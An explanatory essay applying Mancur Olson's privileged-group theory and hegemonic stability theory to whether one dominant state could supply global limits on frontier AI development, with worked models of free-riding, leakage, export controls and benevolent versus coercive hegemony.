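# Privileged groups and hegemonic provision of global AI restraint

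## What is a privileged group, and what does hegemonic stability theory claim?

A privileged group is one in which at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to justify providing it without help from the others. The American economist Mancur Olson introduced the term in 1965, in a general account of why groups so often fail to act on their members' shared interests. During the 1970s, scholars of international relations applied his reasoning to states. Their argument, known as hegemonic stability theory, was that a hegemon, a state with far more of the relevant resources than any other, could provide an orderly world economy largely on its own, and that this order would decay once the hegemon declined.

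The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence. Suppose every government believed that the most capable AI systems might cause a catastrophe, and that AI restraint, meaning binding limits on developing or releasing such systems, would make every state safer. They would still have to settle who gives something up. A state that holds back its own developers loses revenue, scientific results and perhaps military strength, while even states that hold nothing back share the added safety. So each government has a reason to favour limits and to hope that the others will bear them. A treaty is the usual remedy, but if states form a privileged group on this issue, one of them might find it worthwhile to pay for restraint, or to impose it, without waiting for one.

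### Public goods and free-riding

A good is public if nobody can shut others out of it and one party's use leaves no less for the rest. Clean air is the textbook example. Because people can enjoy such a good whether or not they contribute, many will free-ride, which means benefiting from the good while leaving others to provide it.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, used a looser idea, the collective good. A good is collective for a particular group if, once any member has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the other members, whether or not users crowd each other. The same good can therefore be collective for one group and private for another. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but an ordinary private good for people who must buy a seat in the stands. Olson also noted that what one group values can harm another, as with tariffs and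 military spending. With AI, the relevant group could be all states or only those that think the danger is serious, and the analysis depends heavily on which group is meant.

Olson's best evidence that people free-ride even when they have strong motives to contribute was taxation. A national government can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and it supplies law and order, which everyone needs. Yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions. Olson thought members of a small group had some reason to contribute, because if one held back, the others might too and the good would vanish. He thought this reason had no force in large groups, where nobody notices one missing contribution and so nobody reacts to it. The world has nearly two hundred states, but only a few can build a leading AI system, so the AI problem is closer to the small-group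 case.

### Olson's test

Write Vg for the value of the good to the whole group, C for its total cost, and Fi for the fraction of the group's gain that goes to member i. The gain to that member is then

Vi = Fi × Vg

and member i profits from paying the entire bill whenever Vi > C. Putting Fi × Vg in place of Vi and dividing both sides by Vg gives the same condition in another form:

Fi > C / Vg

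A group is privileged if at least one member's share of the benefit is larger than the cost as a share of the total benefit. If a good costs a tenth of what it is worth to the group, any member with more than a tenth of the benefit gains by buying it for everyone. Inequality makes this condition easier to meet. Ten equal members would just miss it, since each gets exactly a tenth, but ten members would meet it if one got much more than the rest. Olson also applied the test to firms that cut their output to keep a price up.

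In a hypothetical example, four states, W, X, Y and Z, want a network of telescopes that would spot large asteroids on course for the Earth. The network costs $30 billion and is worth $100 billion to the four of them together, so the threshold C / Vg is 0.30.

| State | Share of the gain (Fi) | Gain (Vi), $bn | Net result if it pays alone, $bn | Net result if W pays, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.40 | 40 | +10 | +10 |
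| X | 0.25 | 25 | −5 | +25 |
| Y | 0.20 | 20 | −10 | +20 |
| Z | 0.15 | 15 | −15 | +15 |

Only W passes. It ends up $10 billion better off even after paying for the whole project, so the group is privileged. Oddly, the last column shows that every state that paid nothing has a larger net gain than W.

Passing the test settles whether someone buys the good. How much they buy is a different question, and on this Olson was gloomier. Suppose W could extend the network to smaller asteroids for another $20 billion, and that the extension is worth $40 billion to the four states together. The group would gain $20 billion from it. W's share of the extra benefit, though, is only $16 billion, so W stops at the basic network. In Olson's general version, with T for the amount of the good, the paying member keeps buying until

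Fi × (dVg/dT) = dC/dT

which is the point where its own fraction of the next unit's benefit just covers the next unit's cost. The group would do best at dVg/dT = dC/dT, which counts everyone's benefit. Unless one member receives all of the gain, the payer stops too soon. A state that supplied AI limits on these terms would set them where its own exposure to the danger justified the expense, and they would probably be weaker than the world as a whole had reason to want.

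Olson also warned that large members may pay more than their share. Once W has built its network, X already has more of the good than it would have bought by itself, so it has no reason to add any. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by the word. He thought this imbalance might help explain why large countries bore disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations, and why neutrality appealed to many smaller ones.

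W could try to make the others contribute by threatening to cancel. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would leave W $10 billion worse off, giving up $40 billion in benefits to save $30 billion. But it is more credible than Olson supposed. He doubted that such a threat would work because a cutback hurts the large member more than the small one. That is true of the benefits lost, $40 billion for W against $25 billion for X, but it leaves out W's saving. A powerful state also usually has other ways of applying pressure.

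### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Even for a privileged group, Olson claimed only a presumption that someone will provide the good. If several members each have enough incentive to provide it alone, each may wait for another to do so. He did not expect them to keep making that mistake forever, but that is little reassurance if the harm can occur while they wait.

If the telescopes cost $45 billion instead, the threshold rises to 0.45 and no state passes, although the network is still worth more than twice its price. W and X together would receive $65 billion, so they could split the bill and both come out ahead. Political scientists call the smallest set of states that gains in this way, even if all the others free-ride, a k-group. The full group of states is what Olson called intermediate, because no member will pay alone but the members are few enough that each notices whether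 the others are contributing. If W stops paying, X's burden jumps and X may stop too. W can foresee this and may keep paying because of it, or it may hold out for a better bargain. Olson considered the outcome indeterminate, but he did say that such a group gets nothing without at least tacit coordination, which becomes harder to arrange as the number of members grows.

Finally, if the same benefit is divided equally among a thousand members, each receives a thousandth, nobody comes near the threshold, and nobody would notice if any one member dropped out. Olson called such a group latent. It will not provide the good unless someone adds what he called selective incentives, which are punishments or rewards given to each member according to whether they contribute. Tax penalties do this within a country, but there is no tax collector between countries, which is a large part of why international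 relations theorists became interested in members big enough to act alone.

### Kindleberger's stabiliser

Olson wrote mainly about firms, unions and lobbies. Charles Kindleberger, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the case about states in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) traces his argument to history and experience more than to theory. Kindleberger had lived through the Depression, and in 1947, as a State Department official, he helped draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe.

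Kindleberger wanted to explain why the depression that began in 1929 was so deep and lasted so long. Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* reproduces the passage in which he answers that no country did three jobs the system depended on. Some country had to keep its market open to goods that producers could not sell elsewhere, keep making long-term loans abroad when a downturn would otherwise stop them, and provide emergency credit in a panic. All of this is expensive. Cheap imports hurt producers at home, and money lent in a crisis may never be repaid.

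The crisis of 1931 is the clearest illustration. It began with banks in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre. As Eichengreen and DeLong recount, German banks held deposits in Vienna and London's merchant banks had lent to Germany, so the crisis spread to Berlin and then to London and New York. Investors who could not tell which banks were sound helped it spread. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, reviewed the possible rescuers. The Bank for International Settlements tried to raise loans for Austria, but it was new and far too small. The Bank of England considered Britain too weak to lend more to central Europe. The United States and France did not yet recognise responsibilities beyond their own borders. The United States had even raised tariffs steeply in 1930, which provoked retaliation from some forty countries.

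Stability of this kind looks like a public good, because when one country halts a panic, others whose banks survive benefit without contributing. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, set out the argument that providing it requires a dominant state. Small and medium-sized countries know that their own contribution would hardly alter the outcome, so they look after their private interests and hope that another country steps in. Only a hegemon has both the power to make a difference and enough reason to do so. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer", a country willing to take on an undue share of the burdens. This country corresponds to Olson's large member, which provides the good while smaller members free ride.

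The United States fits Olson's theory less well than it seems to, though. It had the means to act and, on Kindleberger's account, a great deal to gain, since the collapse ruined everyone's private interests along with the common one. Yet it held back, for reasons that Cohen describes as political. Perhaps a careful estimate would have shown that the gain to the United States was smaller than the cost, but Kindleberger plainly did not think so. The likelier lesson is that a net gain to the country does not guarantee action. Its leaders also have to see the gain and be able to act on it at home.

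### The two claims of hegemonic stability theory

Cohen credits the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner with building Kindleberger's diagnosis into a theory of how international order rises and falls. Gilpin argued in 1975 that a liberal world economy requires a power to manage it. He later added that the strongest states write the rules to suit themselves, so newcomers try to rewrite them as power shifts. Krasner reviewed a century and a half of commercial history in 1976 and concluded that trade is most likely to be open while a hegemon is rising. Unlike Kindleberger, who saw the hegemon as a benevolent leader, both men saw it as self-interested and, when necessary, coercive. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, insisted on keeping the benevolent and coercive strands apart. Robert Keohane named the theory in 1980, although he disagreed with it.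 He summarised it as the claim that domination by a single country most favours strong international rules that states obey.

Hegemonic stability theory makes two claims. The sufficiency claim is that where a hegemon exists, it will supply order. The necessity claim is that without a hegemon, nobody will. A plan for American-led limits on AI relies on something like the sufficiency claim. It doesn't rely on the necessity claim, since other routes to restraint would be welcome.

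The claim that cooperation requires a hegemon has held up poorly. It does not follow from Olson, whose intermediate groups sometimes succeed with no member large enough to provide the good alone. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane granted that dominant states often play an important, even crucial, part in creating international rules. But he held that cooperation could outlast their dominance, partly because states that expect to deal with one another for years have a motive to keep their promises now. He revisited this position three decades later in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016). In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) formally modeled repeated dealings in which states of unequal size contribute to a public good each period. Participation generally rose as the leading state grew weaker, although the contributions were shallower. This is nearly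 the opposite of what one would expect if cooperation depended on a hegemon.

The historical record offers only limited evidence for or against the theory. In the mid-1970s Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all believed that American hegemony was over, or nearly so, and warned that the open economy would erode. When Webb and Krasner returned to the question in 1989, international trade had kept growing faster than output, but the American position had also stopped shrinking. The United States produced about 58 per cent of the combined output of the OECD, the organisation of advanced market economies, in 1953, and about 40 per cent in both 1970 and 1986. The survival of open trade therefore does not refute the claim that a hegemon is necessary, because the United States was still the hegemon. But the failed forecast cannot count as evidence for the theory, and little other evidence remains.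 Stone and colleagues, who call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", point out that it began as a generalisation from just two cases, late Victorian Britain and the United States around the 1950s. Later tests on trade gave mixed results.

The sufficiency claim needs repair too, since the United States was the rising economic power in 1929 and order collapsed anyway. The natural repair is to require a hegemon that is willing as well as able. Pushed too far, this requirement makes the claim a truism, because a state that can supply order and wants to will presumably do so. The claim is useful only if one can say beforehand when a hegemon would be willing. Olson's inequality does that, at least roughly, by comparing the hegemon's own gain with the whole cost of supplying order. It leaves out the possibility that a hegemon could gain more by exploiting weaker states than by serving them,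 an objection that Stone and colleagues attribute to John Conybeare. Joanne Gowa replied that a hegemon concerned about its long-run reputation might refrain from exploiting them.

Snidal pointed out that both strands assume the thing at stake is a public good. That is doubtful for trade. Gowa observed that members of a trading system can keep outsiders from enjoying its benefits, as China learned during its long wait to join the World Trade Organization. Safety from a catastrophic AI system seems to fit the assumption better than free trade does, because nobody could withhold it from a state that had refused to help.

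### What a limit on AI would restrict

Proposals for AI restraint mostly concern frontier systems, the most capable models at any given time. A developer trains such a model on text, images and other data, usually for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, and then needs more chips to run it for users. The processing power of these chips is called compute. A limit could cap the compute used in a single training run, forbid training or release of models with particular dangerous abilities, or restrict how widely a developer may deploy an existing model. Compute gets special attention because inspectors can count chips and exporters can refuse to ship them, whereas software and research ideas are easy to copy. The supply of chips is also unusually concentrated. American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures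 most of them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced kind. Firms in the United States and Japan make much of the other equipment and many of the specialised materials, and South Korean firms lead in the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The states whose firms supply these indispensable inputs make up what one can call the chokepoint coalition. The United States is its strongest member but does not make all of the inputs.

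## Can one state supply AI restraint by limiting only itself?

Olson's test rests on the assumption that one member's money is enough to produce the good. The asteroid telescopes met this condition, because W could build the whole network and nothing that X, Y or Z did would stop it from working. A limit on AI depends more on what other states do. If one state holds its developers back while developers elsewhere carry on or speed up, it bears the burden of restraint and may get very little safety in return. So we need to know how a state's efforts combine with everyone else's before we ask whether it gains enough to make restraint worthwhile.

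### How separate efforts combine

In the simplest case, contributions add up, so a ton of pollution avoided in one country is as good as a ton avoided in another. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much of the good as its smallest contributor provides. If each landowner on a low coast builds a stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how well they are all protected. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets the largest single contribution and the others add nothing, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one finds it. If three states contribute 1, 4 and 10 units, the group gets 15 units when contributions add up, 10 under the best-shot rule and 1 under the weakest-link rule.

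The incentive to free-ride also differs. A landowner who skimps on the sea wall gets flooded along with the neighbours, and so cannot free-ride on their work, whereas a laboratory that expects another to find the cure can save its money. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that voluntary provision falls short of the ideal by much less under weakest link than under simple addition, and by more under best shot. Experiments under all three rules, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), strongly confirmed this prediction.

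Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, applied the scheme to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He was more hopeful than Hirshleifer about best-shot goods. He argued that somebody will probably develop a new vaccine if even one country passes what is in effect Olson's test. An American charity funded the research behind both polio vaccines, which the whole world now uses. The two economists do not really disagree, because Barrett asked whether anyone provides the good at all and Hirshleifer asked how far the amount falls short.

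Barrett also had a category called mutual restraint, for goods that countries supply by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces his examples, which include not using or testing nuclear weapons. The category describes what each country contributes but not how the contributions combine. Fallout from nuclear tests adds up, so every test avoided helps a little. But if one escaped pathogen could start a pandemic, ten careful laboratories offer little protection when an eleventh is careless.

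### What one state could contribute

"AI safety" covers several goods, and states' contributions combine differently for each. A state could pay for safety research, warn others of accidents, restrain its own developers, or force other states to restrain theirs.

Safety research is close to a best-shot good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, classifies advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) this way because everyone can use such a method once it is found. A leader may even want its rivals to have such a method. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), gives a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised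 nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

AI safety methods will not always be so easy to share, because some of them also make systems more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it more useful as well as better behaved. Unlike a vaccine, which protects the person who takes it, a safety method that slows a model down or delays its release puts the developer who adopts it at a disadvantage. Even if one state discovers such a method and shares it, it cannot make everyone use it.

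Warning is a mixed case. One government's report of an accident is enough for the whole world, but often only the government of the place where it happened can report it. Barrett describes how the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, secret while it spread, and within weeks it had gone around the world. They had no legal duty to report it, since the health regulations then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A developer that lost control of an AI system would have similar reasons to keep quiet. A hegemon could pay for monitoring and share everything it found, but it could not report on laboratories it was unable to observe. The gaps in coverage would be in the least candid states, so warning depends largely on the weakest link.

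A state that restrains its own developers contributes to mutual restraint, but how much this achieves depends on what other states do. Blomquist and colleagues describe two ways it could go wrong. Developers might move to places with lighter rules, which the paper calls "regulatory flight", and unsafe development in any one place could endanger people everywhere. Flight reduces the value of a state's restraint if contributions add up, and one careless developer could cancel that value under a weakest-link rule, where the least restrained developer determines how safe everyone is.

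Enforcing restraint on others looks more like a best-shot good, which a single effort can supply. Barrett's examples of such goods include peacekeeping and stamping out a disease at its source, and he treats the American-led war that restored Kuwait's sovereignty as a similar kind of public good. A strong enough state or coalition might do the whole job, leaving others nothing to add. When enforcement works by refusing to sell something, any state that is the only maker of an essential part can stop production by withholding it, but if several states make the same part, all of them have to refuse.

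People often confuse unilateral restraint, in which a state limits its own AI development whatever others do, with unilateral enforcement, in which it makes other states limit theirs without their agreement. Neither needs a treaty, and a state could adopt either one without the other.

### Firms that cut their output

Olson himself studied a case of restraint, asking when one of several firms that sell an identical product would sell less to raise its price. All the firms would like a higher price, but each would prefer that a competitor do the cutting.

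The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, E, which is the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. Assume, as Olson did, that an extra unit costs nothing to make and that the other firms do not react. A firm that sells one unit less loses the price of that unit. It also gets a little more for every unit it still sells, and the larger its share of the market, the more this is worth. The gain at least matches the loss when

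Fi ≥ E

where Fi is now the firm's share of the industry's sales. Olson showed that this is the same rule as his general one, with the higher price as the collective good and the lost sales as its cost.

Suppose an industry sells 100 units at $10 each and E is 1/4, so a one per cent cut in output raises the price by four per cent. A firm that sells 40 units takes in $400. If it gives up one unit, the price rises to $10.40 and it takes in $405.60, so the cut pays. If a firm that sells 10 units gives up one, its revenue falls from $100 to $93.60. The dividing line is a market share equal to E, here a quarter. With a thousand equal firms, E would have to be 1/1000 or less before any of them cut. When the large firm cuts, its competitors together gain $24 without cutting their own output, more than four times what the large firm gains.

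By analogy, a state that has a large enough stake in AI safety and controls enough of the world's dangerous development might limit itself without waiting for others. The problem is the assumption that others won't react. In a market, competitors have a strong incentive to sell more when the price rises.

Olson's distinction between inclusive and exclusive collective goods explains why the reaction is so damaging. A tax cut is an inclusive good because one firm's gain takes nothing from another, so a group lobbying for one welcomes new members, who may help with the costs. A high price is an exclusive good because customers will buy only so much at that price, so each firm's sales come at the expense of the others. The distinction depends on the good rather than on the members, so the same firms form an inclusive group when they lobby for a tariff and an exclusive one when they try to raise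 their price.

A firm that skips its dues to an industry lobby gets any tax cut it wins for free and leaves the other firms about as well off as before. But if a firm stays out of a price agreement, it can keep expanding at the high price until it has taken all the business of the firms that cut back. So a price agreement usually needs every firm that remains in the market. This gives each firm unusually strong bargaining power, since it can demand most of the gain in return for joining. If they all try this, there may be no agreement.

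AI restraint has features of both. Safety from a catastrophe is inclusive, because one country's safety does not reduce another's. But a state that holds back gives up customers, engineers and perhaps a military lead that others can take. A holdout that takes them by building more dangerous systems makes everyone less safe, so it is much more like a firm that undercuts a price agreement than one that skips its dues.

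Olson notes the main exception in a footnote. One holdout need not defeat the other firms' restraint if its costs rise so steeply with output that it has no reason to expand much, though it will still tend to do better than they do, and at their expense. This is the theoretical case for export controls on chips. If the controls make each extra unit of compute much more expensive for a holdout, it cannot take much advantage of everyone else's restraint. They can therefore work without the holdout's consent and without stopping its AI development completely, but they would do little about chips it already owns.

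### Leakage

A simple model shows how much expansion by others a state could tolerate. Let c be what it costs the state to cut its dangerous AI development by one unit, and b the benefit that the state itself would get from the cut if nobody filled the gap. Leakage, written ℓ, is the share of the cut that others make up by doing more. The state then keeps only b(1 − ℓ) of the benefit, so unilateral restraint pays if

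b(1 − ℓ) > c

which is the same as ℓ < 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, leakage has to stay below 2/3.

| Leakage (ℓ) | Benefit that remains | Net gain per unit cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| 1/3 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 2/3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 |

The same correction applies to Olson's firms, whose condition becomes Fi(1 − ℓ) ≥ E. If the firm with 40 units cuts its output and competitors replace half of the cut, the price rises only to $10.20 and the firm's revenue drops to $397.80. The firm would need half the market for a cut to pay.

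Barrett identifies two sources of leakage in the case of pollution. When one country cleans up, the others have less to gain from cleaning up themselves, so they may do less of it. Cleaning up also raises costs for the first country's industry, so production moves to places that have not followed. Both could happen with AI, and the chip market could be a third source of leakage. If American developers stop buying the most advanced chips, the manufacturers will look for other customers, possibly at lower prices, unless somebody forbids the sale. Self-restraint without export controls could therefore make computing power cheaper for developers who show no restraint.

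Two environmental agreements illustrate how much leakage and cost matter. Anomaly's (2009) book review of *Why Cooperate?* contrasts the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Montreal included trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, while Kyoto bound only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 unrestricted. Anomaly adds that cheap and effective substitutes existed for the ozone-damaging chemicals but not for fossil fuels. In the model's terms, Montreal had a low cost c and a way to keep leakage ℓ low, and Kyoto had neither. AI looks more like Kyoto on cost, since a less capable system is often a poor substitute for a more capable one.

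The model assumes that a unit of development is equally dangerous wherever it happens, and this is at least one assumption that favors restraint. If the developers who fill the gap are less careful, each unit they add does more harm than the unit it replaces. If it does 50% more harm, the remaining benefit is b(1 − 1.5ℓ), and with the same numbers leakage has to stay below 4/9 instead of 2/3. If the state also loses military ground to its rivals, that is a further cost, which lowers the limit more.

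Some limits are worth adopting alone even when leakage is high. Barrett notes that the first unit of pollution a country avoids often costs almost nothing. At a leakage of 0.9, the state in the example still gains 0.3 from each unit it cuts, so any cut that costs it less than that is worth making alone. A government might well forbid a few reckless experiments with no commercial value. A long pause in frontier development would be expensive, so the case for doing it alone is much weaker.

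### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In the cases considered so far, a cut by one developer always reduces the danger, even if others offset part of the reduction. Unilateral restraint is less promising if the overall risk depends on the least restrained capable developer.

Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, has cited the limits of unilateral restraint as a reason for changing its own policy. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version (Anthropic 2026). It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company separates what it will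 do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave *Time* magazine a similar reason, saying that unilateral commitments did not seem sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

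Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its policy says the situation it describes has not yet arisen. The reasoning could still be right, but it is stronger for a company than for a country. When one American company pauses, its customers can immediately switch to another. A national limit would bind all American companies at once, leaving only leakage to other countries. Since several of the leading developers are American, this would prevent much of the leakage.

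The harsher rule is also too harsh if taken literally. If each developer runs its own independent risk of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are small, they roughly add up. A developer that stops removes its share, however careless the rest are. The rule fits better where a catastrophe becomes likely once anybody builds a system of a certain capability, because the timing then depends on the first developer to get there. Suppose the leader would need two years, its nearest follower three and everyone else at least six. If only the leader stops, the system arrives one year later. If the leader also makes the nearest follower stop, the delay is at least four years. One year might be very valuable to people working on safety, but the leader gets the other three or more only by enforcing restraint on its follower.

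Hirshleifer's result suggests a more hopeful reading of the same situation, because no state can free-ride if every state's restraint is indispensable. Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1, and that every state gets the full benefit if all hold back and nothing otherwise. A state that expects the others to hold back gains 2 by joining them and nothing by staying out. Hirshleifer thought such conditions explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

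But this works only if every state wants the good and trusts the others to provide it. A state that expects one holdout loses 1 by showing restraint, so it won't show any. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a state that sees little danger, or a large prize for finishing first, has no reason to stop. One such state is enough to undo the arrangement, because the leader's restraint would reassure the others only about the leader.

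### Would followers slow down too?

Leakage could also be negative. Followers learn from a leader's published research, copy its products and hire its staff. If the leader slows down, followers have less to copy, and total development could fall by more than the leader's own cut. With ℓ = −0.2, the state in the example would get a benefit of 3.6 for each unit instead of 3.

There is decent evidence that research spills over between countries. Barrett cites an estimate by Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister that research and development in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in a year, nearly half as much as those countries received in official aid. That estimate covers technology in general, and mostly countries far from the frontier, so it does not measure how much a close rival in AI depends on the leader's discoveries.

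The effect would probably fade in any case. A follower can copy only what the leader has already done. While it is well behind, it still has plenty to copy, so the leader's pause doesn't slow it. Once it catches up, it has to do its own research, which is slower but can move the frontier forward. A pause might therefore hold the frontier still until followers catch up and slow its advance after that, but it would not stop progress permanently.

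A leading state's restraint could also affect its rivals by reducing their fear. AI Impacts argued that states might race and neglect safety if they thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. A leader that visibly stopped would remove some of that fear, but it might also encourage a follower that had given up on winning to try again. Blomquist and colleagues allow that great powers might supply some AI safety for their own reasons, as members of a privileged group, but warn that uncoordinated decisions by individual powers could still induce more racing. These arguments about how governments would reason are not backed by measurements, and they leave unclear whether one state's restraint would reduce racing or increase it.

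Companies copy one another's safety policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the companies copied a way of writing down dangers and safeguards, which does not show that competitors slow down when a leader does. Anthropic has since given up its promise to pause alone.

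The Kyoto Protocol offers some evidence that a leading state's choices influence others, though in this case the leader set an example of refusal. After the United States declined to ratify, Australia did the same, and Canada ratified only after some hesitation. Barrett points out that the decision of Canada's closest neighbour and largest trading partner affected its own. Yet many other countries went ahead without the United States. Close allies may well follow an American limit on AI, but most of the leakage would come from other states. The states that matter most are rivals with capable developers of their own, and nothing in this record suggests that they would follow.

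### Restraint, enforcement or both

A hegemon could rely on its own restraint if followers were far behind, depended heavily on its research, or could not get the chips they needed to expand. It would then be close to Olson's privileged position, and the asteroid example would apply fairly well. It would still have to bind all its own developers, because if it limited only one company, development would shift to the others at home.

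Against a capable rival that can expand, the hegemon would also need enforcement, which lowers leakage and so raises the return on restraint. Suppose leakage is 0.8 without enforcement. Each unit the hegemon cuts brings it a benefit of 0.6 at a cost of 1, so it makes no cuts. If enforcement lowers leakage to 0.3, each unit cut brings a benefit of 2.1, for a net gain of 1.1. A cut of ten units then gains the hegemon 11 before enforcement costs, so 11 is the most it should be willing to spend on enforcement. That spending therefore belongs in C, the cost side of Olson's test, along with what the hegemon's own developers give up.

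A hegemon that enforced restraint abroad but not at home might give up less, because its own companies could carry on as before. This would work if the danger came mainly from foreign systems. But if the hegemon's developers are building the most capable systems in the world, they may well reach a dangerous capability first. Holding everyone else back would then protect the hegemon's lead without reducing the largest source of risk.

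## How do benevolent and coercive hegemony differ?

Under benevolent hegemony, the dominant state pays for a public good and lets everyone enjoy it for free. Under coercive hegemony, it makes other states contribute to the good or obey its rules. Snidal stressed that these are different ideas of what a hegemon does, with different implications for who pays and who gains. American-led limits on AI could follow either pattern, with the United States restraining itself or restraining others.

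### Interest and power

A benevolent hegemon must meet Olson's test of having enough interest in the good to provide it alone. This puts it in the awkward position Olson described, where the weak exploit the strong, as Haggard and Simmons (1987) put it in *Theories of International Regimes*. The hegemon doesn't need anyone else's consent, since only it gives anything up.

A coercive hegemon needs power, including a way to find out who has disobeyed. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* (Lanoszka, 2011) traces the idea of a coercive hegemon to Gilpin, who pictured it as something like a government that taxes weaker states to help pay for international order and tilts the benefits in its own favour.

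Write Vh for the hegemon's own gain from the good, C for the total cost, T for what the others contribute under pressure and K for the cost of applying the pressure. Under coercion, Olson's test of Vh > C becomes

Vh > C − T + K

Coercion is therefore the better choice for the hegemon whenever T is larger than K. A coercive hegemon can also supply goods that a benevolent one would not. In the more expensive version of the telescope example, W would not build the network alone because it cost $45 billion and W gained only $40 billion. If W could collect $15 billion from the other three states at a cost of $5 billion in policing and ill will, its net cost would fall to $35 billion and it would build the network. The other three would gain $60 billion in total, so each could hand over a quarter of its gain and still be much better off than with no telescopes.

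A state strong enough to collect $15 billion may also be strong enough to collect $70 billion, which would leave the other three with a combined net loss of $10 billion. Coerced states may therefore end up better or worse off than without the good, depending on how much the hegemon takes and how well they can resist.

Lanoszka reports that Snidal found the hegemon's motive for supplying public goods unclear in Gilpin's account. Gilpin appears to accept that supplying them makes other states readier to accept the hegemon's dominance. That would give the hegemon a reason to leave those states with a net gain, because taxing them more than the order is worth to them would defeat the purpose. But this protects weaker states only if the hegemon cares what they think.

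A state's consent also doesn't reliably show whether hegemony is benevolent or coercive. A weak state may agree to the hegemon's terms because it has no real alternative. But people may also pay tax willingly once they see that evaders get punished, Lanoszka notes. Likewise, a government that feared AI might accept limits on its own developers because the hegemon would enforce the same limits on developers elsewhere.

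Rewards make benevolent and coercive hegemony even harder to distinguish, since Haggard and Simmons count them, along with punishments, among a coercive hegemon's tools. As a rough test, a state faces a threat rather than an offer if refusing would leave it worse off than if the hegemon had done nothing.

### When does a hegemon stop paying?

*Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) presents a small model of how an economy's relative size affects its willingness to pay for a stable, open world economy. The players are the United States, the European Community and Japan. Each player's benefit is a tenth of its percentage share of the OECD economy, so a player with half the total output gets 5. Producing the good costs 4.2.

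The United States can pay the whole cost, offer to share it, or free-ride. The other two players can only offer to share or free-ride. If two players share, they split the cost equally, but bargaining and monitoring add 2.4 to the total, so each pays 3.3. A player that offers to share and finds no partner loses 2.1 and gets nothing.

The model's solutions are Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The table shows the most important outcomes, with sizes roughly matching those of 1960 and 1975.

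| Sizes (US, EC, Japan) | Who pays | US | EC | Japan | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 35, 5 | US alone | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 50, 35, 5 | US and EC | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 50, 35, 5 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 40, 35, 15 | US alone | −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 40, 35, 15 | US and EC | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 40, 35, 15 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

With the 1960 sizes, somebody always supplies the good in equilibrium. If nobody else paid, the United States would, because it would gain 5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8. The only dispute is over who pays. The United States would rather share the cost, while Europe would much rather free-ride, which brings it 3.5 instead of 0.2. When the United States pays alone, Europe's net gain is more than four times the American one, although Europe's economy is smaller.

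The United States cannot easily escape this arrangement. If it offers only to share and Europe keeps free-riding, no one provides the good and the United States loses 2.1. Hausken and Plümper suggest that the United States began providing the good when Europe lay in ruins and had little to contribute, and kept doing so because everyone had come to expect it.

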